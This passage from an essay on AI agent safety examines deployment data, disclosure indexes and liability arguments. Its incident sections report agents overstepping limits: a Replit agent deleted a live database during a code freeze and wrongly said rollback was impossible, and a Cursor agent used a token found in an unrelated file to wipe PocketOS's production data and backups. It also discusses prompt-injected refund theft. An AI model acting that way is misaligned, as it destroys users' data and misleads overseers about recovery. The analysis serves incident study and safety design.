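Claude classified each call using the agent's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. It estimated how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an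 email to a customer.

The 80% doesn't measure how many builders follow the guidance, because an agent that can't delete files but holds an unrestricted payment key would still count as having a safeguard. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications of agent traffic by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. A transcript can contain the words of a person who isn't steering the agent, as in the refund agent's traffic, where every task starts with a customer's email.

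But Anthropic also says customers may review an agent's work in systems it can't observe. Checking transcripts by hand wouldn't reveal that review either, so the true share could in principle be higher than 73%.

Claude also can't verify a safeguard that it has only read about in its instructions. The standard passage that Anthropic's API adds for computer use could lead Claude to believe that a builder has a sandbox when none exists.

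Anthropic sampled tool calls rather than customers, which gives busy agents more weight. Suppose one coding agent has a safeguard and makes 8,000 calls a day, while ten shops each run an agent that has no safeguard and makes 200. Then 80% of the calls come from an agent with a safeguard, although ten of the eleven agents have none.

Nearly half the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The refund agent is far from typical. Of its 200 daily actions, 90 are emails and 20 are refunds, so about 55% are hard or impossible to reverse. Anthropic couldn't distinguish real work from security tests, so some of the riskiest calls in the sample may not have affected anyone.

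### What agent makers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what companies publish about their agents. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were widely used or came from major companies, could do general-purpose work, and were publicly available by the end of 2025. Some are first-party agents, and others are built on other companies' models.

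The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation, papers and product demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. A second person checked every entry. The companies then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concerned safety, making 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries, or 56%.

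| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

These figures reflect what has been publicly disclosed, not how well the agents are protected. The Index uses "None found" when the researchers found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. They found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents, but some of the other 21 may well use one too. HubSpot, for instance, hired an outside firm to try to break into its agent platform but didn't publish the methods or results, so customers can't tell from the test how secure the platform is.

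Nearly all the agents rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so the guidance of three providers is relevant to most of this market. Nine agents let customers choose among several providers' models. Only four agents had their own safety reports, as opposed to reports on the underlying model, and all four came from those three providers. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields.

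Many companies that build on these models pass safety duties on to their own customers. Zapier and Salesforce offer optional guardrails, and business platforms generally leave customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. HubSpot requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. A shop that builds its refund agent on such a platform might never read the model provider's guidance, even though the platform has left it some of the duties that guidance covers.

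### Open-source code, exposed servers and surveys

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| What the code contains | Projects |
|---|---|
| Approval or authorization controls | 143 of the 156 that can send data or trigger actions outside the project (92%) |
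| Sandboxing or other isolation | 103 of the 148 that can run commands (70%) |
| Limits on websites or browser data | 87 of the 119 that can control a browser (73%) |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 99 of the 155 that could leak them (64%) |
| Tests with planted instructions or similar attacks | 8 of all 157 (5%) |

The 92% figure overstates how many projects ask a person for approval, because the category also includes software that checks a caller's access key. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control was present, not whether it worked or whether people who installed the project left it on. The sample also includes first-party coding agents such as Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

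Even so, most of these projects include some of the recommended controls, but very few test them against an attack. Dai and colleagues also found that projects didn't always apply a control to every way of taking the same action. The shop could make this mistake by requiring approval in its refund tool while leaving the agent's browser logged in to the payment service.

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public setups for coding agents and found risky or nonstandard configurations in 409 (15.4%). Among setups that connect to tools through MCP, 24.5% had at least one tool without a fixed version, so an update could change the tool after the builder had reviewed it. The researchers didn't measure whether these problems led to harm.

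Scans of the internet give a worse impression. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of the MCP servers tested had no OAuth layer, a common way to control who may connect. It also reports 687 tools that could run system commands without any access controls. But about 42% of the servers disappeared between two scans roughly three days apart, so many may have been short-lived experiments.

Such scans also tend to miss builders who follow the advice on isolation. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) acknowledges that its search may have missed servers behind firewalls or on private networks.

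OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, is meant to run on its owner's device, but *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that about 500,000 copies were exposed to the internet in late March 2026. Attackers could have used known flaws to run their own code on more than 15,000 of them. Some owners exposed their agents deliberately, and others did so by misconfiguring the container.

Surveys suggest that many professional builders are more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Pan and colleagues, found that 74% of respondents had people check whether an agent's output was correct. That figure includes checks during development, so it doesn't mean 74% had a confirmation step. At one company they studied, the agent only recommends actions, and engineers carry them out. According to a summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), the researchers surveyed 306 practitioners,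 and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene.

Neither figure shows how well people supervise these agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most earlier research was conceptual or used artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study oversight in real workplaces.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software for its customers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with it when the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a post in which Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data.

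Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing," according to SFist (2025). Both restrictions depended on the model following instructions. OpenAI's 2023 white paper on governing agents had already proposed limiting what agents can do and requiring approval for some actions. The providers now tell builders to enforce such limits in software.

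Following that advice would almost certainly have prevented the deletion. If the agent had had access only to a development database, it couldn't have deleted the live one, even if the model ignored its instructions. Replit introduced this separation afterward, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. A sandbox alone wouldn't have been enough, because an agent on an isolated machine can still delete a remote database if it has the password. A confirmation step in Replit's software might have worked, since any proposed change during a freeze should have looked suspicious.

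The data was recoverable. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent wrongly claimed a rollback was impossible, but Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back, according to Vanlightly. OpenAI advises checking the result of an action in the system itself instead of trusting the model's report, and this applies to recovery too.

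### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a third-party coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline of the following 30 hours in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

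A news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) and an account on bubbles.town describe the sequence:

1. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it found that its credentials didn't match.
2. Instead of asking for help, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
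3. It searched the code for a way to do this and found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task.
4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token could also delete production data. Railway's API carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
5. Railway stored the volume's backups on the same volume, so the backups disappeared too.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions that some of the details come from the chatbot's explanation. But the permissions were broad and the confirmation was missing, regardless of why the model acted.

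| Precaution that Anthropic recommends | What happened | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep keys out of files the agent can read | The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Yes, unless the agent had found another key |
| Give the agent minimal privileges | A token for managing domains could delete a database | Yes, if Railway had offered a narrower token |
| Limit network access to permitted sites | The agent reached Railway's API | Yes, if the staging task didn't need that API |
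| Have a person confirm consequential actions | Nobody confirmed the deletion | Only if the person had understood the command |

The first precaution is the most convincing because PocketOS could have taken it without Cursor or Railway changing anything. The last is the least reliable because testers often approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Anthropic addresses its guidance to builders, which here means Cursor's maker. But the agent used PocketOS's token, and Railway's API accepted it. Cursor's maker could restrict the files and commands available to its agent, but it couldn't reduce the powers of a token that another company had issued. Anthropic warns that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine a well-trained model.

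PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the missing data from off-site copies, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. A recent backup stored elsewhere would have made the outage much less serious, though it wouldn't have prevented the deletion. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* reports that Railway has since patched its API.

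### First-party agents that deleted files

Providers' own agents have also deleted data. In 2025, according to Vanlightly, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was trying it out. In September 2026, ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* summarized a report that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files and then apologized. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes this as an allegation.

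If the figures are right, Claude Code deleted about 470 files a second. A user who took five seconds to notice and stop it would have lost more than 2,300 files. Watching an agent and interrupting it is therefore a poor defense against mass deletion, even for an attentive user. Limiting how many files the agent may delete without approval would be more effective.

Google and Anthropic each made both the model and the harness, but the agents worked on users' files. A sandbox that lets an agent change its own workspace protects everything outside that workspace but not the files inside, so the user needs a copy that the agent can't reach. Users of a first-party agent therefore still have some duties when it works on their own computers.

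### Why incident lists don't give failure rates

These cases can't show whether API-built agents fail more often than first-party agents, because people reported them only after something went wrong. Larger collections have the same problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyzes 695 incidents from public catalogs but excludes every case in which an agent didn't cause an actual failure or harm. Such a collection can show how agents fail, but it contains no successful uses for comparison.

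In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records, including the Replit case. In 92 of them, an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. These records are a reason to test agents for ordinary mistakes as well as attacks, but, as Kumar and colleagues warn, they can't be used to estimate failure rates. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in how people view these risks.

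For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also give no information on whether safeguards worked, so nobody can use the registry to calculate how often builders had followed the guidance before an accident.

Human approval seems very effective in one registry comparison, which covers generative AI systems where the agent itself acted.

| Type of agent | Records | Attacks or accidents in actual use | Records with real harm |
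|---|---|---|---|
| Needs approval for a consequential action | 25 | 2 | 2 (8%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 | 32 (54%) |

The difference mostly reflects how the cases became public. For agents that need approval, 23 of the 25 records are security flaws or demonstrations that researchers reported, and these rarely involve a victim. The other two cases both caused harm. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted their full catalog so that each type of agent had the same mix of sources, the shares were 41% and 45%. Even those figures are unreliable, because the catalog contains so few real failures of agents that need approval.

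News coverage also affects which failures enter these lists, because the main incident datasets consist of cases reported in the news, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). A deleted database at a startup whose founder posts about it is much more likely to appear than ten duplicate refunds at a kettle shop. The records can also contain errors. One report in the AI Incident Database dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25," but April 25 was a Saturday, and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as April 24.

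Some reports leave unclear whether a failure involved an API-built or a first-party agent. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent was unsupervised and had access to the production server. To classify this failure, a researcher would also have to know who built the agent and who made its model.

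The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use the agents, how often the agents fail, and what share of failures becomes public. As a formula, incidents = uses × failure rate × share reported. Invented figures show how misleading the number of incidents can be on its own:

| | API-built agents | First-party agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Sessions | 60 million | 5 million |
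| Reported incidents per million sessions | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of failures reported | 2% | 30% |
| Actual failures per million sessions | 10 | 2 |

The API-built agents have four times as many reported incidents, but only a third as many per session. With a correction for unreported failures, they fail five times as often. Different assumptions about use and reporting could reverse the result again.

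Providers have some of the missing data for their own products. Anthropic studied how people work with Claude Code using about 400,000 sessions from roughly 235,000 people. But it has no reliable way to group API requests into sessions, so it can't count sessions the same way for its customers' agents. A fair comparison would also have to cover similar tasks, because a failed edit to a test file and a refund to a thief's card would each count as one failure.

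## Arguments for and against leaving safety duties with builders

Without reliable failure rates, the case for leaving safety duties with builders rests mainly on four premises:

1. Builders know their own use of an agent better than the provider does.
2. Builders control the harness, where most precautions have to operate.
3. Builders bear enough of the loss from an accident to take care.
4. Providers can detect and punish builders who don't take care.

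Builders have the knowledge and control to take precautions, and they have a reason to because they could face losses or punishment. Either risk could be enough. For example, a shop that stands to lose $9,000 of its own money has enough reason to take precautions even if the provider doesn't threaten to punish it.

### Testing the premises

Builders' knowledge matters most when the right precaution depends on the business. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos prepared an agent to handle its IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for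 another 30% and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A model provider couldn't have worked out those categories from API traffic.

But a builder can know its business well without knowing much about the model. The kettle shop knows its return policy, but it may never have heard that an agent can repeat a payment after a dropped connection. The best reply is that knowledge about the model is easier to pass on. A provider would have to learn every shop's return policy separately, but it can explain repeated payments to all its customers in one paragraph, although this only helps the builders who read it.

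Builders also have less control over the harness than the argument requires, because several companies may each supply a part. IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, companies that build agent systems, the organizations that deploy them, and users. In the PocketOS case, Railway had issued a token with permissions that Cursor's maker couldn't reduce. A builder can still refuse to connect a tool it can't restrict. The drug company MSD, for example, confines outside vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default. But MSD has 75,000 employees and can press a vendor for narrower permissions, while a kettle shop would usually have to do without the tool.

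The premise about losses holds for mistaken refunds, which the shop pays for itself, but it is much weaker for harm to other people. Suppose the shop's agent has a 1% chance each year of leaking customer records and causing $500,000 of harm, which is an expected harm of $5,000 a year. If the shop has only $60,000 to lose, its own expected loss is at most $600 a year. A precaution that removes the risk for $1,000 a year would be well worth the money overall, but the shop would lose money by paying for it.

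Insurance could correct this, since an insurer covering the full $500,000 would charge less if the shop took the precaution. But a shop with $60,000 has little reason to buy $500,000 of cover unless someone requires it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes a certification system for agents, suggests that high-risk agent providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond first.

Punishment by the provider adds little incentive to take the precaution in this example. The five-day suspension in the earlier example would cost the shop about $690 in staff time at $25 an hour. If the provider had a 5% chance of noticing the missing precaution, the expected penalty would be about $34. Even if detection were certain, it wouldn't be worth spending $1,000 on the precaution to avoid a $690 penalty. A permanent ban would be a stronger deterrent, but monitoring reveals little about a builder's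 precautions, and a careless builder may be able to switch providers. Providers can more easily react to results, such as the same refund going out ten times, but by then the harm has happened.

The argument for delegation is therefore fairly strong when the builder loses its own money and weak when the victims are strangers.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Different safety duties can go to different parties. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider," the party that could have prevented it at the least expense. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. This question is difficult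 for AI agents because the provider may understand the danger while only the builder can act.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar test, based on each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy harm afterward. Different companies may meet these two criteria best, since the shop may be best able to prevent a leak but have the least money to pay for the damage.

Identifying the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost also doesn't justify excusing everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that would bear none of the loss is likely to invest too little in preventing it.

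| Duty | Cheapest party | What others still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cap spending | Builder, or the payment company | Provider includes a cap in its sample code |
| Detect prompt injection | Provider | Builder limits what a successful attack can do |
| Train reviewers | Builder | Provider explains how the model tends to fail |
| Keep logs | Builder for executed actions, provider for proposed ones | Both use IDs that let an investigator match the records |

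A shop's programmer can write a spending cap for its refund agent in an hour or two. The provider would first have to learn each shop's normal daily refunds, and it still couldn't enforce the cap in the shop's own harness. A payment company might do better than the builder. If it refused to refund any card except the one used for the purchase, it would protect all its merchants, including those who never read any guidance.

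Injection detection, by contrast, is cheaper for a provider to build once than for each customer to build separately. Suppose a good filter costs a provider $10 million and serves 50,000 customers, or $200 each. If every customer spent $2,000 on its own filter instead, the total would be $100 million, and each customer would learn only from attacks on itself. Anthropic's first browser safeguards hardly helped its strongest model, so the shop's $2,000 filter would probably be poor too.

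The shop should still share responsibility for these attacks. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that the developer of a language model and the company that deploys a product on it should both be liable for designing against attacks such as injecting biased data. The same reasoning applies to the refund theft, which works only if the model follows the instructions in the email and the tool can send refunds to a new card.

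Reviewers need different training for different jobs. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, teaches its customers that its agents may misread unusual career paths. A general model provider would have trouble writing such lessons for every profession. However, training can't prevent the fatigue that comes from too many approval requests. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also warns about this fatigue.

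Only the builder can log what its harness did. The builder also has to give the agent its own account. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, told NIST that when an agent logs in as a person, investigators can't tell from the records which of them acted. But a builder can alter its own log, perhaps to hide a mistake. The provider's record of proposed actions would expose the change, unless the builder has a zero-retention agreement.

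Some economists would give providers more of the safety duties. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that AI developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous or as developers' knowledge advantage grows. This is a good reason to leave injection detection to providers, but not to make them responsible for the spending cap, which works equally well however autonomous the model is.

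### The comparison with cloud computing

Cloud companies have long divided security duties with their customers. Under its shared responsibility model, Amazon Web Services (AWS) protects its buildings, hardware and basic software, and customers protect their own data, passwords and settings. Banks and other large companies widely use this model, which suggests that customers can carry out difficult security duties.

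Many builders have also made serious mistakes. In 2019 an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall at Capital One, an American bank that used AWS, and took records on about 106 million people. A US regulator fined the bank $80 million. Other AWS customers had made similar mistakes. The intruder had scanned AWS for badly configured accounts and took data from more than 30 organizations.

The research firm Gartner predicted that customers would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025. People often repeat this forecast as a finding. Whether customers are at fault depends on which duties the cloud company assigned to them.

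In April 2023, AWS changed a default that had caused trouble, so that new storage folders block public access unless the customer changes the setting. Customers have the same formal responsibility as before, but they no longer expose a new folder by accident if they do nothing.

Builders have a harder job than cloud customers in some respects. A correctly configured storage service should refuse every unauthorized request, but a model may follow instructions in a stranger's email even when the builder has instructed it correctly. The model can also change while the harness stays the same, which is why IMDA recommends reviewing an agent after a model update. A model provider can't inspect the refund limit on the shop's machine, whereas a cloud company can scan its servers for public folders and warn their owners.

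### Does delegation only move the blame?

A more fundamental criticism is that assigning duties that nobody verifies shifts blame without reducing risk. When Anthropic's new clause on responsibility for agents took effect, the refund tool became no safer unless someone at the shop had read the clause and changed the code.

The blame may also fall on someone with little power over the design. *Data Governance* notes that the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not. An employee who approved a thief's refund request may take the blame even if a manager had set a pace that made careful review impossible.

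*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) studies a related problem with mock jurors. The jurors first divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed an AI system, and the system itself, then divide it again without the system, which can't pay. In one example, the system's share is 15%. If the company took on all of it, the company's share would rise from 40% to 55%. Any part that went to the victim would reduce her compensation.

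One alternative is to make the provider pay. The same study cites a 1944 opinion in which Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A provider could add a small charge to every API bill and use the money to compensate a shopper whose medical complaint leaked, even if the kettle shop had no money. But a flat charge would make careful shops pay for careless ones and give neither a reason to improve. To charge by risk, the provider would have to inspect its customers' systems.

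Inspection could become intrusive. To confirm that employees really review refunds, the provider might ask to see their response times, the approval screen and the emails they read. A clinic would have good reason to refuse, and even the shop's customers might object to another company studying their complaints.

Uniform rules would also be a poor fit for many agents. In the earlier example, careful review of every action cost the shop $250 a day but prevented only $54 in losses. A bank whose agent could send $1 million to the wrong account might find the same review worth the cost.

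Central control could also hurt competition. A compulsory $10,000 annual audit would cost the shop nearly three times the $3,600 it pays for its API each year, but only 1% of the API bill for a company that spends $1 million. Providers also sell their own agents, so a provider that approved other companies' harnesses could favor its own products. *Delegation Rights* anticipates similar behavior by online platforms and would hold them responsible for "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement." *Liability and Insurance* answers the competition objection by citing scholars who expect AI to produce natural monopolies anyway. That may be right for companies that train the largest models, but it's much less plausible for the many companies that build agents on them.

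These are good reasons for providers not to control every harness. They don't show that builders carry out duties nobody checks.

### What Singapore and NIST propose

Singapore leaves most responsibility with the organizations that deploy agents. When the government launched IMDA's framework in January, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) emphasized that humans are ultimately accountable. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

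IMDA's framework is more useful than a general statement of responsibility because it explains how organizations can check their controls. IMDA recommends that they attempt forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the software stops them. They should also prefer fixed software limits to prompt instructions, prevent anyone from deleting records of failures, and have the agent refuse an action if the approval system fails. IMDA also recommends measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond.

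IMDA tells organizations to clarify each party's obligations in their contracts and to ask suppliers for keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, the organization should consider another supplier or give the agent a smaller job. The shop could limit its agent's job by keeping it away from medical complaints, but it would have little chance of renegotiating a large provider's standard contract.

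NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out the broad aim that people can use agents securely and with confidence. The program supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more concrete plan, a practice guide for businesses on giving agents their own identities, limiting what they may do and linking their actions to the people who authorized them. The first phase would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. Even with such a guide, each organization would have to do its own risk assessment.

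NIST is also adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI. On October 20, its page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposals and offered an outline only for predictive systems. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence.") On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defenses against them, with comments open until December 18.

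NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers ten voluntary practices, including monitoring, preserving evidence and notifying the government. The three US agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents. Their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an attacker directed. If a refund agent followed a thief's planted instruction, its actions would not count as a control incident, even if it broke every limit the shop had set.

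### Ways to verify some duties

Safe defaults need the least inspection. In its August post, NIST says that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path," or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents. A provider could apply this to its sample code by including a payment tool that won't run until the builder enters a maximum amount. The builder could still choose "no limit," but the software would record who chose it, when and why.

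The record wouldn't prevent a careless choice, and builders who wrote their own harnesses would avoid the question. But after a theft, an insurer or court could use it to tell a deliberate decision from an oversight. An opt-out can also have limits, as in Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, which lets developers permanently approve certain commands but can ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

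For riskier uses, a provider could ask for evidence that a control works before it grants access. Existing verification programs mainly check the customer's identity and intended use. The kettle shop could also run a test to show that the harness rejects refunds the model proposes beyond the $1,500 daily cap. But a single test has the same weakness as OpenAI's old app reviews, because the shop could remove the cap the next day.

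Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, has a more durable method for its own payroll agent. As IMDA describes it:

1. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer.
2. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential.
3. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits and records the attempt.

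IMDA doesn't report how many mistakes or attacks this has stopped. But the idea could address part of the surveillance objection. If a payment company accepted such a credential from the shop, it could enforce the $1,500 cap on every refund without anyone reading the customers' emails.

Independent audits are better suited to checking human review, which no credential can verify. IMDA says a low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything by habit, but it could also mean that the agent is usually right. An auditor could find out which by planting mistakes, as Anthropic did in its experiment with testers. If the auditor added 20 bad refunds to a month's cases, a reviewer who catches 60% would stop about 12, and one who catches 13.6% would stop about three. The provider would need to see only the result. The auditor might still be too lenient if the builder paid for the audit and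 could choose another auditor next year.

If the provider hosted the agent, it could verify the sandbox and its network rules, but not whether a refund is correct or an employee is paying attention.

The kettle shop could get most of what it needs, at very little cost, from a default refund limit and a payment company that enforces it. An audit would make more sense for a health insurer whose agent recommends refusing claims, because patients can't inspect the review process and may suffer far more than the insurer if that process fails.
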